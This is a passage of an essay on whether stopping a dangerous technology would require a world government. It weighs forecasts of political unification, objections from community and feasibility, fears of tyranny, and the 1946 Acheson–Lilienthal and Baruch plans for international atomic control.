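Some researchers look at the number of independent political units rather than at motives. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a 2005 lecture, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million such units around 1500 BC. Most of them were villages. By 2005 there were 193. Wendt cites an earlier estimate of Carneiro's, from 1978, of 600,000 in 1000 BC.

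Carneiro thinks war caused most of this decline. In the Amazon basin, villagers who lost a war could farm somewhere else. Villagers on the coast of Peru lived in narrow valleys hemmed in by desert, mountains and sea, so the losers had to stay and submit to the winners. Villages merged into chiefdoms this way, and chiefdoms merged into states. In an interview, he called the trend toward a world state "irresistible", but said that a world state, if it happened, would take hundreds of years, maybe thousands.

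If the number of political units fell at a constant rate from half a million in 1500 BC to 193 in 2005, it halved about every 310 years. At that rate, only one would be left around AD 4350. Starting from the 1978 estimate gives a date nearly four centuries earlier. Neither date supports Wendt's guess of 100 years. At the first rate, about 154 states would remain in 2105, and the world would have two states for the last three centuries before unification. A rivalry between two states that each held half the planet could be as dangerous as the Cold War.

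More elaborate studies also give distant dates. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, used 289 archaeological cases covering 12,000 years and concluded that a world state was likely to have appeared by AD 5000. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, used an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight. If one state held 90 per cent of the world's land and ten others held 1 per cent each, the effective number would be about 1.2. They project that the effective number will fall to one around 3700 if states are measured by area, and around 5000 if measured by population. Combining these dates with estimates based on the largest states gives 4600. They warn that projections are not predictions, and that the number and size of states have often changed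 completely within a century.

Over the last century, for example, the world has split into more states. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Some of the later members, such as Switzerland and Japan, already existed in 1945, but most of the increase came from the end of the European empires and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. The largest political unit is also smaller than it was. The British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land in 1920, while Russia, the largest state today, holds about 11 per cent.

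*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* says decolonisation has "somewhat masked" the long trend, which it still finds in the growing size of the leading power, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans. Wendt goes further and counts decolonisation as evidence for his theory. In 1945 most people lived in empires that did not recognise them as equals, and he thinks they had to win that recognition before they could willingly join anything larger. The Baltic states, which regained their independence from the Soviet Union in 1991 and joined the European Union in 2004, fit his account well. But Britain left the Union in 2020, though nobody had denied it recognition. And if the theory counts both rises and falls in the number of states as support, that number is no evidence for it.

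Nuclear weapons make the extrapolation even less reliable. Carneiro says that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily, which leaves conquest as the main cause of the trend. But nobody can now conquer a country with a large nuclear arsenal without risking destruction. Conquest could keep absorbing weak states but stop at the nuclear powers, which are the states a world authority would most need to control.

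### Would it come in time?

Even if a world state were certain to form, that would not show that stopping a technology requires one, because rivals might stop it themselves first. It would show that a world state is possible, which many critics deny. But a government that expects a dangerous technology within ten years would get little help from a world state not expected until 2103, let alone 4600.

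*Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* proposes a programme to achieve significant democratic integration within three decades, which is much closer to a useful date. But the programme depends on persuading people, so it lacks the one advantage of an inevitable world state, which would come about without persuasion. Wendt also warns that trying to speed up history is dangerous, because people who believe a world state is inevitable could use that belief to justify war against those who refuse to join. He says a similar faith in history led to some of the worst excesses of Nazism and Bolshevism.

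The processes supposed to unite the world also require repeated disasters. In Wendt's account, states fight, suffer, remember and slowly change, and Bostrom likewise expects a catastrophe to speed up unification. This could work for a danger that leaves most people alive to learn from it, but not for one that destroys civilisation the first time.

Of these routes, only a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology, which Bostrom describes, could plausibly produce a singleton within a few years. That route would not help anyone trying to stop those technologies, because someone would have to build one of them first.

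## Could a world government be set up at all?

If the world doesn't unite by itself in time, governments would have to set up a world authority deliberately, and most people doubt that they ever would. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* calls this the objection "that anyone can see immediately". It answers that states have always formed when warring groups with different cultures joined something larger, and that seventy years before the paper was written, nobody sane would have predicted a union of France and Germany. These examples show that enemies can unite, but many of the earlier unions were made by conquest, which is not an option against nuclear powers, so it matters what made the voluntary ones possible.

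### Does a community have to come first?

Niebuhr thought a community had to be cohesive before it could be given a government, whereas the world federalists imagined states creating one by contract. In "The Myth of World Government" (March 1946), which Lovin discusses in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, he argued that every human community had "a long history of organic cohesion" before its members began to reshape it deliberately. A constitution could organise that cohesion but not create it, and the world as a whole didn't have it.

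The federalists' favourite example was the American founding, and Niebuhr thought it had misled them. The thirteen states had just fought a war together, and most of their citizens shared a language. Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, adds that the Constitution's awkward compromises came from real conflicts of interest, which better drafting would not have removed. He also points out that the first *Federalist* papers appealed to fear of Britain, France and Spain. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Deudney counts this as a protection against tyranny, but it also removes one of the main reasons states have united.

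Still, Americans' sense of community was fairly weak in 1787. Virginia ratified the Constitution by 89 votes to 79 and New York by 30 to 27. Rhode Island held out until 1790 and then ratified by two votes, after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it. Americans' loyalty to their country is supposed to have made their government possible, but much of it developed under that government. The same happened in France, where an official survey of 1863 found that about a quarter of the population lived in places where people did not speak French. Schools and conscription did a lot to turn them into Frenchmen. So a government can help to create a community, though the French government took centuries to do it and used a good deal of force.

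The European Union is a better test, because its members joined voluntarily and had recently been at war. Six governments began in 1951 by pooling coal and steel. The members now share a parliament and a court, and most share a currency. This counts against a strict reading of Niebuhr, since the institutions came before much of the trust. The same six governments signed a treaty for a common army in 1952, but the French parliament rejected it two years later. Defence is still a national matter, and *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* notes that the Union could not stop Britain from joining the Iraq war. A world government meant to stop a weapon would need power over defence from the start, and Europeans have not handed that power over in seventy-five years.

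The political scientist Inis Claude had long sided with Niebuhr in this debate, but in 1974 he published a retraction of sorts in the Virginia Quarterly Review. He now thought that real community exists only in small groups where people know each other, such as a village or a college. He doubted that even London or New York was a community, let alone the United Kingdom or India. Successful states, he argued, don't need to be communities, because they can keep the peace among the many communities inside them. He summed up his argument as "not that the necessary is impossible, but that the impossible is unnecessary", meaning that community on a large scale is impossible but a government can work without it.

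If Claude is right, Niebuhr was asking the world to meet a condition that no large country has met. But Claude did not conclude that a world government was within reach. He thought a state works only if its communities are willing to adjust to each other and its leaders are good at helping them do so. He therefore thought people still faced the old problem of getting hostile states to live together.

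### Two rivals and their fears

In 1945 Niebuhr had also argued, more simply, that it would be easier to build an authority over ten great powers of roughly equal strength than over two. An authority over ten can use the strength of nine against one, but an authority over two can only use one against the other, so enforcing the law would mean fighting the war that the law was supposed to prevent.

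He also expected mistrust between the two countries to block even the first steps. The federalists hoped that everyone's fear of atomic war would overcome this mistrust, but Fagley thought the fear drove the countries apart, because Americans feared Soviet bombs and Russians feared American ones. Campaigning for world government made matters worse, because the Soviet government took it as a threat to rewrite the United Nations Charter against its will. Fagley quotes Senator Arthur Vandenberg's view that "the Soviets would not agree to a world state unless they ruled it", and that the Americans would also refuse unless they ruled it. Russell hoped to overcome this refusal with threats, at the risk of an atomic war.

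Fear sometimes led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate. To settle the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States removed its own from Turkey and Italy. Within a year of the crisis, the two governments had also set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests above ground. But both kept large nuclear arsenals, and a world government would have required them to give up every weapon.

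### If they could agree on that, why not just agree on the ban?

Realists doubt that the two rivals would still need a common government if they trusted each other enough to place their forces under one. Governments that can agree on who will command every army on Earth can presumably agree to scrap one weapon. The proposal would therefore assume the cooperation that a world government was supposed to produce. Deudney makes a similar point, although he wants a world union himself. In a passage that Lewis-Jones quotes, he says that states are far more likely to accept "mutual verifiable reductions in armament" than to create a central body with decisive military power.

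The best reply is that keeping an agreement is a different problem from making one. Every new government has to decide again whether to comply with a treaty, and one bad decision may be enough to wreck it. If states have handed their weapons to a world government, a later national government that regrets this can't simply reverse the decision.

The euro illustrates the difference. The countries that adopted it gave up their own currencies and promised to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national income. France and Germany had both broken the promise by 2003, and the other governments did not penalise them. Many others have broken it since. But no country has left the euro, not even Greece at the worst point of its debt crisis, because leaving would have been too costly.

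The euro also shows the weakness of the reply. Britain and Denmark could see that joining would be hard to reverse, so they insisted on the right to stay out. Giving up armies would be far more frightening, and great powers would be even more reluctant to do it. It also could not happen in a single day. Clark and Sohn wanted states to disarm in stages under inspection, and at each stage a government could have stopped and kept its remaining forces. Until the last stage was over, the plan would have depended on governments repeatedly acting in good faith, as a treaty does.

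So the realists' objection is sound against anyone who thinks a world government is an easier way to get a ban. It is less convincing against someone who thinks a ban would be easier to start than a world government but would not last.

### Would states still be themselves?

Lewis-Jones thinks governments might refuse even an agreement that made them safer, because states also need *ontological security*, a stable sense of what they are. Routines in foreign policy help to meet this need, and a long rivalry can be one of those routines. He cites the political scientist Jennifer Mitzen, who argues that conflict may benefit a state's identity "even as it threatens its body". NATO, for example, describes itself as an alliance that will remain nuclear as long as nuclear weapons exist.

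Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear states cannot be acting to survive, since deterrence gambles with their survival, and that identity must therefore explain what they do. This doesn't follow, because a government may think disarmament is a worse gamble than deterrence. If ordinary fear is enough to explain why states keep nuclear weapons, their behaviour is not much evidence about their identity.

The point about identity is more plausible for armies in general. Many countries tell their history largely as one of defending themselves, and a world government would ask them to give up their own defense. Such stories can change. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and many of its people are now proud of not having one. But Costa Rica is small and had a powerful ally nearby. Lewis-Jones hopes that liberal states will come to see nuclear deterrence as contrary to the values they profess at home,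 and that illiberal states might follow if their national power were secure. The liberal states that have nuclear weapons have not come to see deterrence this way in about eighty years.

### How long would it take?

International institutions with real powers tend to take decades to set up. The United Nations asked its lawyers to study the idea of an international criminal court in 1948. Governments agreed on a treaty in 1998, and the court opened in 2002 without the United States, Russia or China. The court can try only individuals and has no police.

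Governments can move much faster when they want to. The Americans drafted and ratified their Constitution and had a new government running in less than two years. The United Nations Charter took about fourteen months from the first formal talks to its entry into force. But the great powers gave up very little in it, because each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto any action against itself. It also took a world war to get them to negotiate. Craig warns, in another passage Lewis-Jones quotes, that a compromise to end anarchy could not come after a nuclear war. Governments would therefore have to act at wartime speed before the disaster.

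Fagley also worried about the harm the attempt would do in the meantime. He thought that a campaign against the veto, for example, might wreck the United Nations before the powers had learned to work together. His worry applies to any quickly advancing technology, since diplomats could use the years they spend on a world constitution to negotiate something smaller.

### What do people say they want?

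Both supporters and opponents of world government have often assumed that the public would never accept it. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, tested this assumption by surveying more than 42,000 people online between 2017 and 2021. The 17 countries surveyed contain 54 per cent of the world's population. Within each country, the survey randomly assigned people to read about one kind of world government. One version gave no details. Another was democratic, with elections or other ways for citizens to take part. A third had "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth was democratic and had the same division of powers as the third. People answered on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

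| Version of world government | Support, each country counted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

People were randomly assigned which version to read, so the wording must have caused most of the difference. They seem to dislike the bare phrase "world government" more than they dislike the limited, democratic kind that most modern advocates have in mind.

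Support for the democratic and limited version was about 71 per cent in China and 56 per cent in Russia. The United States was the only country where a majority opposed it, by 55 per cent to 45. The American figure is uncertain because the sample of 1,063 people was divided among four versions and nearly a third of them gave no answer, which leaves roughly 180 for each version and a margin of error of about seven points. But 70 per cent of Americans opposed the version with no details, a majority well outside that margin. Ghassim and Pauli also found that support was generally lower in more powerful countries, which a world authority would need as members.

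The survey shows that most people in the world don't reject the idea out of hand. It is much weaker evidence of what governments would do. The question didn't mention handing over the army, paying taxes to a world treasury or obeying a law that one's own country had voted against. More than half of the Chinese supporters chose "somewhat support", the mildest option, and the Chinese government would not need to consult them. An American president would need two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Support in a survey also doesn't mean that people are pressing for change. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* found that most people don't regard the present system of global governance as highly undemocratic.

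### What would it prove if nobody could set one up?

Even if the objections are right and no world government will exist in time to matter, stopping the technology could still require one, just as a patient can need a new kidney when no donor can be found. The objections therefore don't show that there is another way to stop the technology, though people sometimes draw that conclusion. Anyone who believes a world government is both necessary and impossible should start preparing to live with the technology.

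A critic has to show that world government is unnecessary for stopping a dangerous technology. Claude showed this about community by pointing to large states that keep order without it. The equivalent here would be a case of rivals giving up a dangerous technology without a higher authority over them.

Only the realists' objection to feasibility bears directly on whether a ban requires a world government. If the trust needed to create a world government would be enough for a ban, then a ban doesn't need the government, at least for as long as the trust lasts. The other objections may even make a ban look less likely. Niebuhr thought mistrust was an obstacle to a treaty against the bomb as well as to a world government. A treaty would require inspectors to search laboratories, mines and almost every type of factory, he argued, and the searches would themselves breed suspicion. He expected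 neither a treaty nor a world government to be possible for decades. He suggested instead that the United States try to reduce Soviet fear, perhaps by sharing what it knew about the bomb, but he admitted that no American government would dare to offer this.

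## Would a world government become a tyranny?

Even if governments overcame all these obstacles and created an authority strong enough to stop a technology anywhere, many people would oppose it because they expect it to become a tyranny. Einstein feared this too, though he feared another war more. A world government might oppress its citizens, its members might go to war over who controls it, and if it did turn bad, it might never end.

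### Kant and Rawls on despotism

Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) gives the classic warning that a world government would become a tyranny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He expected a single power over all nations to become a "soulless despotism", crush what was good in people and finally collapse into anarchy. A government can be both cruel and weak because a ruler whose distant provinces ignore the law is tempted to send soldiers, who can terrify people without governing them.

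Kant warned that a universal monarchy would become a despotism. He thought reason demanded a world republic of free and equal citizens, but he settled for a voluntary league of states that could not coerce its members. Koenig-Archibugi notes in *The Universal Republic* (2024) that scholars disagree about why. Kant may have feared that the republic would also decay into despotism, or he may have noticed that states "do not at all want this".

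In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls thought a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as peoples tried to win their freedom. But he meant a single regime with all the legal powers that national governments have now, much more power than most world federalists wanted it to have.

Koenig-Archibugi complains that Rawls dismissed the world state by citing what Kant had written two centuries earlier. The complaint is fair, because Kant's reason, that a world government would be too weak to enforce its laws, is less convincing now. In 1795 a letter from London took about half a year to reach Calcutta, and officials there could do much as they liked in the meantime. A modern government can send orders to every district in a second. Weak enforcement is therefore less likely, but a world government's subjects would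 also lose the protection that distance gave people in the old empires.

### Fighting over the centre

Around 1306 the French lawyer Pierre Dubois doubted that any sane man could believe in one ruler for the whole world, because an attempt to establish one would bring endless wars and rebellions. Kenneth Waltz made a similar argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), calling the prospect of world government "an invitation to prepare for world civil war".

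Waltz reasoned that states will hand power to a central agency only if it can protect them from each other. The stronger and more frightening the members are, the stronger the agency has to be. But a stronger agency also gives each member more to gain by controlling it and more to fear if a rival does. Both the gain and the fear would be greatest if the agency held the last legal stock of a terrible weapon.

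The American union shows how this can happen. Seven southern states seceded before Lincoln took office. He had not yet done anything to them, but they had lost control of the presidency and did not expect to get it back.

A constitution can make control of a government less worth fighting over. After a short civil war in 1847, the Swiss set up a federal executive of seven people who take turns as president for a year, so the presidency isn't worth a war. The Swiss cantons, though, were far less dangerous to one another than the great powers are. Seven members of a world executive could also share power, but if they had to decide whether to stop a great power from rearming, the great powers would care very much who the seven were.

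### A tyranny that never ends

The economist Bryan Caplan worries about a despotism that, unlike Kant's, never ends, in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues that policy failure did not bring down the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. The Nazis fell only because foreign armies defeated them. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people and still ruled until their own deaths. Communist rule softened or collapsed later, when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it.

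Regimes were therefore most vulnerable at succession, when they had to find new leaders as committed as the old ones. Caplan thinks the existence of freer countries made such leaders hard to find, because senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves that people there lived better. A regime could isolate itself, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it would fall behind its neighbours until they could remove it at little risk.

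A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better country to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. Future technology might also help with succession. The ruling party could use brain scans to find secret sceptics in its ranks, or keep the same leader in power indefinitely with a treatment for ageing.

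Bostrom makes a similar point about singletons. When one state ruins its economy today, other states may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or inspire its people to rebel. With a singleton, he writes, "All the eggs are in one basket." He adds that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger. The Cato Institute mainly stresses emigration, because people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government. Being able to leave matters even to people who stay, since a government that is losing its doctors and engineers has a reason to treat them better. But many people living under dictators today can't get a visa for anywhere else.

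Caplan's account has some historical support. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns cut off most foreign contact in the 1630s and stayed in power for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and showed how far the country had fallen behind. The Qin dynasty fits his account less well. It had conquered all the rival Chinese states by 221 BC and ruled harshly, but rebels brought it down within about fifteen years and revived the names of the old kingdoms. The rebels could remember an alternative, so they did not need a foreign example. A world tyranny would have to suppress such memories, though it would have better tools for this than the first Qin emperor, who reportedly burned books.

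Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. Much of this gap follows from the definition, since a totalitarian world government can hardly exist alongside two hundred independent countries, so the gap is weaker evidence against unification than it first appears.

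Caplan's 25 per cent estimate is more informative. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan answered that world government would come about democratically or not at all, and that a democratic one might still turn totalitarian. So his 25 per cent is mainly the chance of a world democracy turning totalitarian. He admits that his numbers are guesses, and gives them to show exactly what he believes.

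### Thiel on fear as the road to a world state

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, thinks fear of technology could lead to a totalitarian world government. In a talk at Oxford in 2023, he suggested that people should perhaps fear "the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon", according to The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?*. He developed the idea in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes the lectures as surprisingly libertarian.

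Thiel puts the argument in Christian terms. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power shortly before the end of the world. Thiel often cites two stories about the Antichrist's rise, published in 1900 and 1907, and complains that neither gives a plausible reason why people would submit. The New World reports that Thiel's own explanation is modern fear. People terrified of nuclear war, climate change or AI might accept a world state that promised to stop the dangerous technologies. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) quotes him telling the New York Times that the Antichrist would take over by making people "talk about existential risk nonstop", a thesis he called speculative.

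Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory*, explains that Thiel sees campaigners such as Greta Thunberg and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as unwitting helpers of a future ruler. They call for worldwide treaties and regulators, which that ruler could take over.

Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. He adds that if regulators are servants of the Antichrist, nobody can have an honest discussion about whether a particular regulation is good. Thiel's financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but doesn't refute it. Caplan, who had no such companies to protect, had already warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for a world government that turned totalitarian.

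The history of the atomic bomb counts against Thiel's prediction. Fear of the bomb in the late 1940s produced only a failed resolution in Congress and a movement for world government that soon shrank. Fear has done much more to enlarge existing governments. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, widening the American government's surveillance powers. Thiel's warning therefore fits national governments better than a world state.

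### Could a constitution keep it free?

Federalists would guard against despotism by dividing power. A world legislature, courts and police would answer to different people, and each region would keep its own government, so nobody could take over everything by seizing one office. Deudney's negarchy goes further by having no strong centre.

Divided power has a mixed record of preventing tyranny. Weimar Germany was a federation, but in 1932 the national government used an emergency decree to take over Prussia, which had about three fifths of the population. Hitler stripped all the states of their powers within about a year of becoming chancellor, and it took foreign armies to end his dictatorship. India's federal constitution did not stop Prime Minister Indira Gandhi from declaring an emergency in 1975, jailing opponents and postponing elections, but she called an election in 1977 and lost.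 A world state would have no foreign armies to rescue its citizens, so they would have to vote the government out, as Indians did, and they could do that only if the government let them vote.

Koenig-Archibugi has tried to test whether a world democracy would survive. In Democracy Without Borders' *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, he describes training a machine-learning model on several decades of data from nearly two hundred countries to find which features of a country predict that its democracy will last. He then gave the model the features of the whole world as if it were one country, including its inequality and its mix of languages and religions. The model estimated a "rather high" chance that democracy would last, close to the average for countries that have been democratic at some point since 1900.

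This is a problem for people who think the world is too diverse to stay democratic. But that average includes Weimar Germany, Chile before 1973 and many other democracies that failed. Some of them recovered, often with help from democratic neighbours. Every country in the data also existed alongside other countries, so the model can't show what would happen to a state that had none outside it.

Another way to limit the danger is to give the government authority only over weapons, and none over schools, newspapers or churches. How much this protects people depends on the technology. To stop countries from making plutonium, inspectors mainly have to watch reactors and reprocessing plants. If anyone could make the weapon at home, even this limited authority might require Bostrom's plan to film everybody all day. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asks whether people would rather live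 in fear of a biological attack or let inspectors search their freezers for anthrax when there is evidence against them. The choice is easy when put that way, but Caplan calls this best-case thinking because the same government might later want to do much more than search freezers.

The political theorist Luis Cabrera defends world government as a way to protect people's rights. In *Author's Response to GTI Roundtable Global Government Revisited*, Cabrera (2017) proposes giving people votes, courts and ombudsmen, and leaving local matters to local governments. He agrees with the political theorist Joan Cocks that larger institutions would not automatically behave well, and he expects people to keep fighting for their rights within them. He wants to reach world government gradually, learning from experiments in bodies such as the European Union and the African Union. He would reject integration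 if it threatened to harm rights much more than it protected them.

This caution is sensible, but it helps only while people can still reverse course. Regional experiments can reveal problems with courts and elections, but they can't show how a government behaves when no others exist, because every region has neighbours.

Cabrera's examples include people who have appealed to the United Nations about oppression in their own countries. Dalit activists in India, whose caste others once called "untouchable", have asked UN human rights bodies to put pressure on the Indian government. W. E. B. Du Bois took the repression of African Americans to the United Nations in the 1940s. A world government could enforce its answers to such appeals, which would greatly help people whose own governments oppress them. But anyone the world government itself oppressed would have nobody else to appeal to.

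### Weighing tyranny against catastrophe

Defenders of world government can also point out that the present world is already partly despotic. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney argues that nuclear weapons leave a decision about millions of lives to one person, who may have only minutes to make it and doesn't answer to most of the people it would kill. An American president can order a nuclear attack without asking Congress. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry calls this "thermonuclear monarchy". Billions of people are indeed already at the mercy of a few leaders they did not choose. But this is a better argument for abolishing nuclear arsenals than for a world state like Craig's, which would keep an arsenal and need somebody to decide when to use it.

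*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* replies instead that Kant wrote before war could kill nearly everyone. People might now reasonably accept a larger risk of tyranny than he would have, even though the threat of such a war doesn't make tyranny any less likely.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose separate states face a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and unification would cut this to 2 per cent but carry a 20 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. If the catastrophe counts as one unit of harm and the tyranny as T units, the expected harm is 0.10 without unification and 0.02 + 0.20T with it. Unification is the better bet only if T is less than 0.4, meaning that lasting tyranny would be less than 40 per cent as bad as the catastrophe.

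To get this threshold for other numbers, divide the reduction in the chance of catastrophe by the chance of tyranny:

| Chance of catastrophe with separate states | Chance of catastrophe after unification | Chance of lasting tyranny after unification | Unification is worth it if T is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2% | 20% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 6% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 1.6 |
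| 10% | 2% | 40% | 0.2 |

Using Caplan's figure of 25 per cent instead of 20 would lower the threshold from 0.4 to 0.32. But separate states could become lasting tyrannies too, and only the extra risk counts against unification. If separate states already carried a 5 per cent risk, unification would add only 15 points under the 20 per cent figure, and the threshold would rise from 0.4 to about 0.53.

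The risk of civil war that Waltz raises weakens the case for unification more. If unification also brought a 5 per cent chance of a civil war as bad as the original catastrophe, the threshold would fall to 0.15. An 8 per cent chance would cancel the whole benefit, so unification would not be worth it even if the risk of tyranny were small.

T, the badness of the tyranny relative to the catastrophe, depends on what each would be like. If the catastrophe were human extinction and the tyranny ended after fifty years, T could be tiny. If the catastrophe killed 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and the survivors rebuilt, a permanent tyranny could be many times worse. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. T therefore depends heavily on how long the tyranny would last. With a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would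 last a hundred years on average, but with a 0.1 per cent chance it would last a thousand.

Nobody can measure any of these numbers, because there are no past cases to count and T is a moral judgement as much as a forecast. Two people can use the example to find where they disagree, but not to settle whether the world should be unified. Someone who puts the chance of tyranny at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 40 per cent could agree about everything else, including how bad tyranny is, and still reach opposite conclusions.

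Unification also has to be better than other ways of reducing the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a treaty would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but would carry just a 1 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. The treaty would be better if lasting tyranny were more than about a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. So people who dread tyranny could favour an alternative even if it prevented catastrophe less effectively than a world government would.

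## Can an international body control one technology and govern nothing else?

An authority limited to one technology appeals to people who fear both that technology and a world government. The most complete plan for one, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, dates from early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Five consultants wrote it for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, which had asked them how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, was a member.

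### Owning the mines

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the idea they had started with seven weeks earlier, that states would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. They rejected it because making fuel and making bombs involve nearly the same steps, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what the owners meant to do with the product. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that many plans for international control began from this dual use.

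The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank. Good scientists would not want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, because nobody can look for a factory "of whose principle of design and operation one has never heard". Rivals who suspected each other would be tempted to start secret programmes.

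The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Inspectors would not need to find out why a country had opened its own uranium mine, because the mine would be illegal whatever its purpose and would itself be a "red light" warning of a violation.

The plan relied on the facts that nobody could make a bomb without uranium and that rich deposits occur only in special geological conditions. A secret programme would also need many large undertakings, from mining the uranium to building the bomb. If it took five, and inspectors had an even chance of noticing each one, they would notice at least one about 97 per cent of the time. If it took only one, they would miss it half the time.

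Countries could keep research reactors and, later, some power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be hard to turn into a bomb. If the Authority suspected a hidden plant, it might have to convince the International Court before searching.

Under the consultants' plan, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and could respond without starting far behind. The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the host country, and they thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token.

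### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. In *The Baruch Plan*, a speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch kept most of the Authority's powers but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. He said speed mattered because, once the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might produce a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

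Time reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". They had a point, because the clause changed who could authorise punishment but not who could carry it out. Punishing the Soviet Union would still have meant a world war. The consultants' plan already left other states free to respond to a seizure, alone or together. Baruch therefore started a dispute over the veto without making the plan any easier to enforce.

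### Who would go first?

The Americans and the Soviets also disagreed about which steps should come first. Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. The consultants wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, and pointed out that the United States would stay ahead in atomic weapons if the plan collapsed halfway. Acheson's committee was willing to disclose some secrets at the start, which it thought might save a rival up to a year in a five-year programme.

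Baruch's plan required the Soviet government to let foreigners survey its territory and take over its uranium while the Americans still had the bomb. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which states would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. The Americans would then have given up their bombs before they had a reliable way to check whether the Soviets were building one. According to OSTI, the US energy department's information office, the Americans also saw Soviet troops as a threat in Europe while their own army was shrinking.

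Either order left somebody exposed. Smaller steps, such as exchanging a few bombs for a few mines, would have reduced the risk at each stage. But at some point the Americans would have had to destroy their last bomb without being certain that nobody else had one.

The Soviets gave some ground on inspection. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated. Historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, from the Wilson Center, reports that in October a scientific adviser warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Stalin soon told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies.

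Gromyko restated his objections in February 1947 at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*. He accepted that inspectors might take some decisions by majority, but insisted on keeping the veto over sanctions. He also complained that the American plan gave the Authority broad powers, including ownership of plants, without any real means to exercise them. Three weeks later, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he said that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs.

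These complaints could both be true, even though one is that the Authority would have been too weak and the other that it would have been too strong. It might have been unable to stop a superpower from seizing its plants, yet able to meddle in that country's economy every day.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and OSTI considers it to have effectively failed by early 1947.

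A better schedule would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Holloway quotes Gromyko, who concluded forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. The plan's failure is therefore good evidence that neither great power would consent to such a body, but hardly evidence of how well the Authority would have worked.

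### Three bodies that exist

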